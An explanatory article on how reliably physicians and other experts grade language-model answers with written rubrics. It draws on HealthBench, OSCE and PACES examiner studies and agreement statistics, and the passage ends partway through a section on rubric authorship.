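# Reliability of expert-written rubrics for grading model behavior

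## What is an expert-written rubric, and why compare it with a clinical exam?

An expert-written rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a specialist such as a physician or a lawyer writes to grade answers to a particular question. AI developers use these rubrics to assess language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, on tasks that have no single correct answer. Two good replies to a question about chest pain, for example, may have hardly a sentence in common, so a computer can't mark them against an answer key as it would a multiple-choice test. Instead, a physician writes down beforehand what a good reply would contain and which mistakes it should avoid, and a grader checks the reply against that list. Developers also turn the scores into rewards for training, as in *Health-SCORE* (2026), a project on models that answer health questions.

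Medical schools have graded students in much the same way since the 1970s. In the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students complete a series of short tasks while examiners mark items on a checklist or rate the overall performance. Researchers have studied for decades how much OSCE examiners agree and whether the marks reflect clinical competence. Similar questions arise when grading a model with a rubric, but the OSCE findings are about students, so whether each one applies to models needs to be checked.

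### From a question to a score

Rubrics came into AI research from education, and they vary in how finely they divide a judgment. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric holistic if it yields one overall verdict and analytic if the grader separately scores several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. In an atomic rubric, every line is a yes/no proposition, so the grader decides whether the answer does something, not how well. HealthBench, a set of medical test conversations from OpenAI, uses yes/no rubrics.

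A yes/no evaluation runs as follows. The model under test receives a prompt, often a conversation that ends with a user's question, and writes a reply. A grader, usually a second language model, then reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and returns a verdict of "met" or "not met". It repeats this for every criterion on the list. Each criterion has a weight that reflects how much the expert thinks it matters. A negative weight marks a fault, so "met" in that case means that the reply commits the fault and loses points. The score of the reply is

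score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

or, with w for the weight of a criterion and z for the verdict (1 if met, 0 if not), Σwz ÷ Σmax(w, 0).

The overall score is the plain average of the conversation scores. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) points out, a conversation with three criteria therefore counts as much as one with twenty, and a single reply can score below zero. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of an open-source version of the test, only the final average is clipped to between 0 and 1.

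Suppose someone writes that an elderly father is vomiting, feverish and suddenly confused, and a physician has drawn up four criteria for the reply.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +10 | met | met |
| Asks how long the symptoms have lasted | +5 | not met | met |
| Mentions fluids | +3 | not met | met |
| Recommends an unsafe drug | −8 | not met | met |
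| Points | | 10 | 18 − 8 = 10 |
| Score | | 10 ÷ 18 = 0.56 | 10 ÷ 18 = 0.56 |

Answer A only tells the user to call an ambulance. Answer B covers everything the physician hoped for and then recommends a dangerous drug. They get the same score, although probably no physician would think them equally good. This happens because scoring is additive, so points from one criterion make up for points lost on another, to an extent that depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for the drug were −10 instead of −8, Answer B would fall to 0.44. An answer that only mentioned fluids and recommended the drug would score (3 − 8) ÷ 18, or −0.28.

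*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases, does not add up points in this way. Zheng and colleagues argue that an average can reward a reply that is partly correct in scattered places but leaves out key safety checks. Each case has 30 unweighted yes/no criteria, and a reply earns no credit until it meets 10 of them. A reply that meets 9 therefore scores zero, and one that meets 20 scores 11 out of a possible 21, or 52%. The threshold comes from physicians, who wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases and met 10.19 of the 30 criteria on average. That average is so low that either physicians who write freely omit much that matters, or the lists contain much that a sound, brief answer can do without. The threshold would not catch Answer B either, because the benchmark has no penalty for unsafe advice. Zheng and colleagues leave adding one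 to future work.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, released in 2025, is the main example of expert-written rubrics in use. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The work took 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE*. The conversations are realistic but largely artificial. Language models generated many of them, and others came from people trying to make models fail. The speakers include patients and health professionals.

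A typical conversation has 11 criteria, each with a weight from −10 to +10. Zheng and colleagues identify the grader as GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used the rubrics to grade the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. In two typical criteria they quote, a reply gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria in the roughly 3,500 conversations they used described content to avoid, and the rest gave points for content to include.

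The test's makers assigned each criterion to one of five axes. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of the criteria cover completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% context awareness, 8% communication quality and 4% instruction following. A total score doesn't show whether a response lost points mainly for inaccuracy or incompleteness. In the study by Agnoli and colleagues, Google's summaries earned 38.2% of all available points, but 54.2% on accuracy and only 21.6% on completeness.

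Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 consensus criteria recur across 3,671 of the conversations. These cover behaviour that physicians broadly agreed was important. OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts on the 34 criteria to compare the model grader with people. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 such verdicts from 186 of the physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of the cases they judged.

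OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) still reports results on HealthBench and on a companion test, HealthBench Professional. By June 2026 physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example replies for the company, which turns their feedback into further rubrics. Other groups have built similar rubric sets outside medicine, including *PRBench* (2025) for law and finance and *ProfBench* (2025) for chemistry, physics, consulting and finance. Under PRBench's instructions to its experts, each yes/no criterion should assess exactly one thing, and most readers should agree on whether a given reply satisfies it.

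### The clinical exam

The OSCE was created to fix problems with an older kind of exam. Medical schools used to test clinical skill with a "long case", in which the student examined one patient at length and then reported to the examiners, and several "short cases". Two examiners might judge a student on a handful of patients, so the result depended heavily on which patients and examiners the student happened to get. Often nobody watched the student take the patient's history. Newble (2004) reports in *Techniques for measuring clinical competence* that the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States dropped its oral clinical exam after finding that examiners' marks correlated poorly.

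Harden first described the alternative in 1975, and *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (Khan, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2013) traces its spread through undergraduate and postgraduate training. In the original version, students moved between stations on a hospital ward, spending five minutes at each. A student might listen to a patient's heart at one station and answer written questions about the findings at the next, without being able to go back and check something overlooked. Sixteen stations took 85 minutes, and 32 students could finish in a morning.

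At some stations, an examiner watched the student and filled in a checklist whose content the panel had agreed in advance. The checklist for a heart examination included feeling the pulse in both arms and listening while the patient breathed out fully, with yes and no boxes for each item. The designers soon added a box for steps done unsatisfactorily. They also let the examiner give a global rating, an overall judgment with no list of items behind it, by grading general proficiency on a five-point scale from excellent to grossly inadequate. The exam therefore had both instruments almost from the start. At one heart station the two scores correlated at 0.62, so a student could still do well on one and poorly on the other.

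The early evidence for the new exam was modest. Among 33 students who took it, marks correlated at 0.63 with marks in a written test, compared with 0.17 and 0.21 in two groups who took the traditional exam. The higher correlation suggests that the new marks contained less noise, but it is little evidence that they captured bedside skill, since a written test does not measure that.

Newble explains that "objective" in the exam's name referred to the standard tasks and standard scoring, both of which the designers expected to reduce the influence of individual examiners. A modern station lasts five to ten minutes, with one or two examiners and often an actor playing the patient. In some versions, the actor does the marking.

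### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A yes/no rubric and an OSCE checklist have nearly the same form. Experts decide what counts, and every candidate faces the same list. Both cover only a sample of illnesses, since nobody can test a student or a model on every one. Newble recommends planning the sample with a blueprint, a grid that matches skills such as history-taking with clinical problems such as chest pain. HealthBench's labels resemble a blueprint, with five axes and seven themes. The themes range from emergency referrals (9.6% of the conversations) to global health (21.9%). The labels can't show whether these proportions resemble what people actually ask a chatbot.

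The comparison with a clinical exam is weaker for graders. An OSCE student usually meets a new examiner at each station, so one harsh examiner has less effect on the overall result. In HealthBench, one model normally does all the grading behind a score. More than one physician, usually two, judged the same reply only in the data OpenAI collected to check that grader.

Some researchers have put models through the exam itself. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) had actors play patients in 149 scenarios and consult either Google's AMIE system or one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures, although the physicians were working in an unfamiliar medium. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) used live video, with 20 scenarios and 120 consultations.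 They scored each consultation twice, with a general rating form adapted from a clinical exam and with a rubric specific to the case, because they thought that general forms miss what a particular patient needs. Their system came close to the physicians on the general form in important respects, including diagnosis and management plans, but the physicians stayed ahead overall on the case-specific rubrics. The choice of instrument therefore affected how the model compared with physicians on the same consultations.

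The comparison fails most clearly when the rubric is used for training. A developer can use the rubric score as the reward and adjust the model directly until its score goes up. An exam board can't do this to a student, though a student may get hold of the checklist and rehearse it.

The number of stations that fit into a day is a constant worry for OSCE organisers, but it limits model evaluations much less. A model can answer thousands of cases, and Inspect Evals logged about an hour for 250 conversations. However, a larger sample only averages out luck in the choice of questions. If all the rubrics share a fault, such as giving too many points for extra advice, it will bias the scores from 5,000 conversations as much as those from 50.

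The tasks also differ because an OSCE student has to get information from a patient and act on it, while HealthBench grades a single reply. A model can earn points for asking how long the symptoms have lasted, but it gets no answer, so HealthBench doesn't test how the model would use one.

### Reliability, validity and measures of agreement

Reliability is how much a score would stay the same with other graders, other tasks or another author's rubric. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of what it is supposed to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. If the rubric for the feverish father had only one line, "mentions fluids", any two graders would almost always agree, but the score would be close to useless as a measure of good emergency advice.

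The simplest measure of agreement between graders is the percentage of verdicts on which they agree, but it looks too good when most verdicts go the same way. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Say two physicians judge 100 replies on one criterion, and each marks 80 of them "met". If they had assigned those verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 replies, 64 that both marked met and 4 that both marked not met. Suppose they agree on 84. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each physician had marked only 50 replies met, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. Correcting for chance matters for HealthBench, where physicians gave a verdict of "met" on 77% of the criteria they judged.

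Kappa suits yes/no verdicts. For scores on a scale, researchers generally use the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from one source. When that source is the performances themselves, a high value is desirable. For example, if real differences between answers make up 6 units of a total variance of 10, the intraclass correlation is 0.6, and graders and chance account for the other 4 units. Borgohain and Mariathas also calculate it for the physicians who did the grading. In that case a low value is better, because it means that strict and lenient physicians differ little on average.

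Neither statistic is available when only one person grades each performance. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), a single psychiatrist scored each transcript of a model's OSCE-style interviews. The researchers instead reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.963 for an 18-item rating of clinical skills. Alpha measures whether scores on a form's items rise and fall together, so it can't show whether a second psychiatrist would have agreed with the first. The researchers also warn that values above 0.95 usually point to redundant items or to a halo effect, in which the rater's general impression influences every item.

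## How often do experts disagree when they apply the same rubric?

Two physicians who judge the same model response on the same criterion disagree a little under a quarter of the time. Some clinical exams help to explain why. In PACES, the clinical exam for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians, two examiners at each station watch the same candidate examine the same patient and mark without conferring, so any difference in their marks comes from the examiners.

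### Strict and lenient examiners

Examiners call a strict colleague a hawk and a lenient one a dove. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, describe an "Examiner X" from a 1974 analysis of an earlier version of the exam. Of the 367 candidates whom X examined, 46.3% passed, compared with 66.0% of the other candidates. A low pass rate is only indirect evidence of strictness, though, because an examiner may get weaker candidates or harder stations.

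The pairs in PACES offer a way around this problem. McManus and colleagues analysed 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates over nine sittings. If examiner A marks alongside B, and B later marks alongside C, a statistician can compare A with C although the two never worked together, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. The model behind the comparison is

log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = candidate's ability − station's difficulty − height of the mark − examiner's stringency

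where P is the probability that the candidate reaches a given mark, such as "pass". A strict examiner lowers that probability in the same way as a hard station does.

Differences between candidates accounted for 87% of the systematic variance in marks, differences between examiners for 12%, and differences between stations for 1%. The strictest and most lenient examiners were about as far apart as the borderlines for "fail" and "pass". Most examiners were near the middle, so strict examiners ("hawks") and lenient ones ("doves") are two ends of a continuum rather than separate types. Strictness was also fairly stable. Among the 157 examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, estimates of strictness from earlier and later sittings correlated at 0.60.

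Differences in the examiners' strictness had little effect on who passed. After adjustment for strictness, 95.9% of candidates would have had the same result, 2.6% would have passed instead of failing, and 1.5% would have failed instead of passing. A later analysis of the exam, *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, attributes the small effect partly to the use of ten examiners for each candidate.

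The 12% covers only how strict or lenient an examiner is in general. It doesn't include inconsistency, such as when an examiner is harsh to one candidate and generous to the next. McManus and colleagues warn that their model can't detect such inconsistency, so their reliability estimates are probably too high.

Examiners mattered far more in a German exam described in *Fairness and objectivity of a multiple scenario objective structured clinical examination* (Spanke, Raus and colleagues, 2019). The medical school suspected that students were passing on the answers, so it gave each complaint two or three possible causes. For example, one student's patient with chest pain had a heart condition, and the next student's had acid reflux. The researchers wanted to know whether this was unfair to students who drew a harder version. Among 169 students, the scenario accounted for 4% to 9% of the variance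 in grades at a station, while the examiner accounted for 20% to 50%. The average grades given by the strictest and most lenient examiners differed by more than one grade on a five-grade scale.

Those raters had only a 15- to 30-minute introduction to the new format, and only one rater scored each performance. Spanke and colleagues adjusted for students' results at other stations, but they couldn't compare two raters on the same performance, which is possible in PACES. Some of the apparent strictness may therefore reflect weak performances that a rater happened to see.

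Estimates from other exams range even more widely. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a 2008 test of communication skills in which examiners' strictness explained 44% of the variance in scores and students' ability only 10.3%. In some other exams, the examiner effect was less than 1%. The size of the effect depends on the examiners' training, the skill tested and what the analysis counts as part of the total variance, so there is no standard figure to assume for AI rubrics.

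### Parallel groups and shifting standards

In the original OSCE, every student met every examiner, so a strict examiner affected all students equally. Large medical schools now run several circuits of the same exam at once, each with its own examiners. If one circuit's examiners are stricter, its students lose marks, and nobody can tell from the marks alone whether the students or the examiners were responsible.

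To compare eight groups of examiners, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, filmed a few of the 113 students in a 12-station exam and asked examiners from every group to score the same films, four for each station. Of the 96 examiners, 73 agreed to take part. The researchers used these scores to estimate that, for students of equal ability, the strictest group would have given 18.6 points out of 27 and the most lenient 20.5. That difference is 1.3 times the standard deviation of the students' ability, even though all the examiners had scored practice videos in training.

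Correcting for the examiner group changed the scores of 39.8% of students by at least half a standard deviation. The correction changed whether one student (0.9%) passed when the pass mark was so low that nearly everyone passed, but it changed as many as 15.9% of results when the pass mark was closer to the middle of the class.

The method produced a similar gap two years later. *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* (Yeates, Maluf and colleagues, 2023) compared two hospital sites about 37 miles apart and found hardly any difference between them, but a gap of 6.9% of the scale between the strictest and most lenient examiner groups. Adjusting the scores would have changed only one student's pass or fail result, but it would have moved 26.9% of students by at least a tenth of the class ranking. Examiners completed less than half of the video scoring, so these adjustments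 are less certain than the earlier ones.

An examiner's standard can also shift during a session. After several strong candidates, an average one may seem worse than usual, which is known as a contrast effect. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which this effect explained 24% of the variance in doctors' scores, while the doctors' general strictness explained 18%. Their pass and fail decisions on borderline trainees differed by 31 percentage points depending on whether the doctors had just watched good or poor trainees.

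However, Yeates and colleagues did not find this contrast effect in the 2021 exam. Some examiners scored the films between live students, at different points in the session. The films' scores did not detectably depend on whether the students just before them had been strong or weak. The same films did get lower scores late in the session (18.6 points) than early on (19.9). The examiners had task-specific marking prompts and knew the correct diagnosis, which the researchers suggest may have protected them from contrast effects.

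Researchers have measured general leniency among physicians who grade model answers, but the main analysis of the HealthBench verdicts omits the order in which the physicians read the answers. Contrast effects and drift could therefore be present in those verdicts unnoticed.

### Physicians grading HealthBench answers

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each of which pairs one reply with one of the 34 consensus criteria. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the cases, and up to five judged the others. The disagreement rate was 22.5% overall. It was lowest for criteria about hedging (19.2%) and highest for criteria about seeking more context (30.0%). For emergency referrals it was 25.8%.

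To find out where the differences came from, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model with one term for the physician's general leniency and one for how easy the criterion (which they call a rubric) is to meet. Everything else goes into a residual.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |
| Total | 0.1807 | 100% |

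Differences in physicians' general leniency explain very little of their disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion matters more for whether a reply passes, but it explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree.

They had just as little success with other explanations. No two medical specialties differed significantly in their disagreement rates. Physicians who seemed to be judging within their own specialty disagreed no less often, although the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases he or she had judged. Accounting for HealthBench's own topic and axis labels left the residual almost unchanged. Given one disputed case and one undisputed case, a statistical model that used features such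 as the length of the reply identified the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that disagreement is overwhelmingly specific to the case, and that the limit on agreement is largely structural. They liken this to case specificity, the finding that a physician's performance on one case only weakly predicts performance on another.

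### The missing term for the case

The 81.8% doesn't measure disagreement alone, because the model has no term for the case and so differences between replies are included too. Suppose two physicians grade two replies on the criterion "tells the user to call an ambulance". One reply does and the other doesn't, and both physicians judge each reply correctly. They agree completely, yet the verdicts vary. Neither the criterion nor the physicians can explain that variation, because they are the same for both replies, so it goes into the residual together with real disagreement.

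The published figures allow a rough calculation of how much of the variance is disagreement. It does not appear in the paper. Physicians gave a verdict of "met" 77% of the time, so two of them giving verdicts at random would disagree with a probability of

2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354

They actually disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which gives

kappa = 1 − 0.225 ÷ 0.354 ≈ 0.36

When two graders give yes/no verdicts, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.113. The total variance is 0.1807, so disagreement accounts for about 62% of the variance in verdicts, not the full 82% residual. The other 20 points are differences between replies that both physicians recognised, which a grader is supposed to detect. The calculation assumes two graders per case, but few cases had more, so this matters little.

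Differences in general leniency account for 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench and 12% in PACES, but the PACES total excludes variance from inconsistent judgments and chance. Excluding that variance from the HealthBench total too, by the same rough arithmetic, raises the physicians' share to about 6%. The HealthBench physicians still look more uniform than the PACES examiners, but the gap is smaller than in the published figures.

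Kappa was only 0.36 despite 77.5% agreement because so many of the verdicts were "met". In *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), two physicians graded model answers on 911 shared criteria. They agreed slightly less often, on 75.6% of the criteria, but their kappa was 0.51, which implies that "met" and "not met" were about equally common. The imbalance ran the other way for two weak models in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026). Physicians marked most of these models' answers wrong, so raw agreement was high but agreement corrected for chance was lower.

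The Japanese physicians also judged criteria specific to a single conversation, while the HealthBench verdicts cover only the 34 consensus criteria. The Japanese group's higher kappa may mean that physicians find conversation-specific criteria easier to apply, but it comes from one small comparison with different physicians in another language.

Business experts also disagree. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) asked 47 of them to write 413 tasks about decisions at European companies, and two of the experts graded each answer from six models. The researchers compared each pair's rankings of the six answers using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.43 for rankings from a checklist written for the task, 0.35 for rankings from general ratings, and 0.34 when experts ranked the answers by preference. If there are no ties, a tau of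 0.43 means that the graders put two answers in the same order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Borderline answers and missing information

Borgohain and Mariathas found two features that did help predict disagreement. One was the quality of the reply, measured by its pass rate, the share of physicians' verdicts that were "met". Disagreement was highest for replies of middling quality and lower for clearly good or clearly bad ones. The disagreement rate was 1.9% for replies with a pass rate above 94% and 38.5% for those below 50%, though the latter group mixes borderline replies with plainly bad ones.

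The curve is partly an artifact of the method, as Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge, because they calculated quality from the same verdicts that show the disagreement. A reply whose verdicts were all "met" has no disagreement, so the highest-rated replies must have few disputes. Physicians who didn't read the replies and said "met" at random with probability q would also produce an inverted U, because two of them would disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 50% when q is 0.5 but only 9.5% when q is 0.95. When the researchers recalculated quality without the case in question, the share of variation that it explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. Borderline quality still seems to have a real but small effect.

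The other feature was missing information. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had already classified the uncertainty in the user's prompt in a separate set of judgments. They called it reducible if the prompt was ambiguous or left out something the user could have supplied, and irreducible if medicine has no clear answer.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
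| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a dispute were two and a half times as high with reducible uncertainty as with no uncertainty. With true medical ambiguity alone, the odds were practically the same as with no uncertainty, although the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.82 to 1.25) allows for a modest effect in either direction.

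This is surprising if one expects physicians to disagree where medicine is uncertain. One possible explanation is that physicians who agree that the evidence is unclear can easily agree on whether a reply admits it. But if the prompt doesn't give the patient's age, one physician may imagine a child and another an adult. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend adding such missing details to the test conversations.

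Making prompts complete might not reduce disagreement as much as the odds ratio suggests. The uncertainty labels explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also doesn't hold the criterion constant, so the effect could come partly from criteria that physicians find hard to judge, such as whether a reply asks for enough context. Users also leave things out, so a test with only complete prompts would be easier to grade but less like real use.

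Experts can also disagree about incomplete answers. Zheng and colleagues had two groups of physicians, of 90 and 45, grade the same 5,750 answers on up to 30 criteria each. The sharpest disagreements often involved plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital or what follow-up the patient needs. Graders have to decide whether an implied point counts, which an instruction in the rubric could settle but more medical knowledge won't.

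### Clinicians judging replies about mental health

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model replies about serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but these percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement. At 74% agreement, the midpoint, kappa (which makes that correction) would be 0.48 if half of the verdicts were "desirable" but only 0.19 if 80% were. OpenAI doesn't report the actual proportion, so we can't tell which value is closer.

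*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much worse agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm. They used five-point scales with detailed descriptions and had practised together for 90 minutes. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for the individual qualities. It was 0.269 overall, which means that real differences between replies made up only about 27% of the variance in ratings.

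The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide, where the average deviation between raters was 0.60 points, than about those on attention deficit disorder, where it was smallest, at 0.46. Jafari and colleagues call suicide and self-harm the most disputed topics, but in their figures raters disagreed slightly more about replies that might reinforce hallucinations. HealthBench shows a similar but weaker pattern, with somewhat more disagreement than average on emergency referrals.

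Raters agreed least on "boundaries", or how clearly the reply conveyed the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored 4. According to interviews, they differed because Rater C gave high marks only if the reply explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while Rater A was satisfied if the reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested seeing someone qualified.

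On this quality, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it can handle more than two raters. A constant gap in strictness is enough to make alpha negative, even if the psychiatrists didn't hold opposite opinions of each reply. If A always gives a 4 and C always gives a 2, their scores for the same reply never match, whereas two scores drawn at random from all their scores would match about half the time. The intraclass correlation has a related problem, because a rater who gives 92% of the replies the same score leaves hardly any variation for the raters to agree on. The low figures therefore show that these three psychiatrists used different standards, but they are weaker evidence of whether the three would have ranked a terrible reply above a good one.

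*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) shows that clinicians can agree much more closely on the same subject. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom were at some risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation by completing a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their answers determined a rating on each of five dimensions, from "best practice" to "high potential for harm". Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians gave the same rating in 74.7% of instances.

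Several differences could explain the contrast with Jafari and colleagues. The form asked about particular actions, while their psychiatrists rated broad qualities. The form's users all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and got feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations, whereas Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks. Agreement may be higher partly because the company taught its staff a common standard. That is useful for consistent grading but doesn't establish whether clinicians elsewhere would accept the standard.

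Even with the form, when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst, which accounted for 27.5% of the 229 pairwise disagreements. The scoring rule probably contributes, because the most serious fault a clinician ticks decides the rating for the whole dimension. Two clinicians who differ over a single item, such as whether the chatbot offered a suitable crisis line, can therefore give the best and worst ratings to the same response.

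### Error or a difference in values

Some disagreement is error. A tired physician may miss a sentence, or give a different verdict on the same reply a week later. Researchers can measure this inconsistency by showing each person the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. They guess that such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of their residual, but the actual share is unknown because no HealthBench physician judged the same case twice.

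Jafari and colleagues argue that their psychiatrists' disagreement was of a different kind. Rater A put safety first and asked of each reply, "could this hurt someone?" Rater B worried that a safe but cold reply would make people close the chat and not seek help again. Rater C stressed that advice that suits one culture may be wrong for another. Each view is defensible, and each psychiatrist's ratings broadly matched it. The researchers conclude that better measurement couldn't remove such differences, and that averaging the ratings produces a score that reflects nobody's judgment, such as a 3 when Rater A gives a 4 and Rater C gives a 2.

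With only three raters, one for each outlook, the study can't tell whether a rater's judgments reflect a school of thought or a personal habit. The HealthBench data hint that physicians do differ consistently on particular criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to be strict on some criteria and lenient on others, these differences accounted for about half of the variance they had assigned to the criteria, or roughly 8% of the total. That is about three times the share of general leniency. Rater C's insistence on a disclaimer would produce this pattern, but so would a physician misreading a criterion the same way every time.

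Raters can be consistent without their standard being legitimate. The hawks in PACES were fairly consistent over several years, and some may have had principled reasons. McManus and colleagues mention a suggestion that strict examiners want to protect patients, while lenient ones sympathise with candidates. They still treat the differences as unfair and propose pairing hawks with doves, because a candidate shouldn't fail because of who examined them. This makes sense in an exam, where the colleges set a standard that all examiners are meant to apply. But Bentley and colleagues note that there are no universal guidelines yet on what a chatbot must do when it talks to people at risk of suicide. Without an agreed standard, we can't say that either Rater A or Rater C is mistaken.

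The dispute over boundaries is partly about what the rubric requires and partly about values. The rubric didn't make clear enough whether a reply needs an explicit disclaimer. A criterion such as "states that it is an AI and not a professional" would probably have brought the three psychiatrists to the same verdict on nearly every reply. Better wording could therefore remove much of this disagreement, contrary to what Jafari and colleagues suggest. But whoever writes the rubric would still have to decide whether a good reply should contain the disclaimer, and perfect agreement among graders would show only that they applied that decision in the same way.

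Errors and differences in values also call for different remedies. Averaging over more graders reduces the effect of errors, but it hides conflicts of values. Jafari and colleagues would rather preserve the experts' separate judgments, and Borgohain and Mariathas suggest distinguishing contested cases from agreed ones when reporting results. HealthBench's data are poorly suited to this because a one-to-one split between physicians doesn't show whether one of them made a mistake or the profession is evenly divided.

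## How much does the score depend on who wrote the rubric?

Two physicians will rarely write the same rubric for the same question. For the feverish, confused father, one physician might give all 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance. Another might give 5 points for that and 5 for explaining what to do until it arrives. A reply that only recommends the ambulance would score 100% on one rubric and 50% on the other, even if every grader applied both without a mistake.

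Statistics such as kappa can't measure how much a score depends on the rubric's author, because they compare graders who use the same rubric. If the author forgot a criterion or gave one too much weight, every grader's score shifts in the same way, and the graders still agree. To measure the author's influence, researchers have to score the same answers with at least two independently written rubrics for each task.

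*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. It treats a rubric as a sample from a hypothetical complete set of requirements for a task, each with its proper weight. Item-sampling error is the difference between the rubric and that complete set, including any criteria in the rubric that don't belong in the set. Rating error is the difference between a grader's verdict on each criterion and the correct verdict. Agreement between graders is evidence only about rating error.

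In an experiment in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), measuring agreement between graders did not reveal a change of rubric. Six language models graded the same answers with the full rubric and again with only the official answer. Scores were higher by 7.4% of full marks without the full rubric, but the intraclass correlation barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888.

Designers of clinical checklists often try to limit one author's influence with a Delphi process, in which experts comment on a draft in rounds until they agree. In *The Process of Developing an Assessment Checklist for Simulated Infant Respiratory Distress*, one author drafted 17 items in about six hours. Six experts from a single institution then added two items and edited three in the first round, and every change needed unanimous agreement. The 42-item draft of *NeoCheck*, a checklist for newborn life support,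 went to 12 specialists in seven countries. A panel can catch one author's oversights, but it produces only one checklist, so nobody learns how another panel's checklist would have ranked the same candidates.

### Two clinicians, one case

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with 20 clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. They are a different team from the one that tested live video consultations. They studied Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's AI system for turning recordings of consultations into updates to the patient's record. Each of the 823 cases included a transcript and the patient's history; 736 came from real consultations with 168 patients, and 87 were synthetic.

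Two clinicians worked independently on each case. Each compared three to five notes from different versions of the system, chose the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric, typically with five weighted criteria. A language model then scored the notes from 0 to 1 on each criterion.

The researchers accepted a rubric only if it reproduced its author's preference. The model scored the best and worst notes three times each, and the lowest score for the best note had to beat the highest score for the worst. For example, a rubric would pass if the best note scored 78, 80 and 83 and the worst scored 61, 70 and 77, but it would fail if the worst note scored 79 even once.

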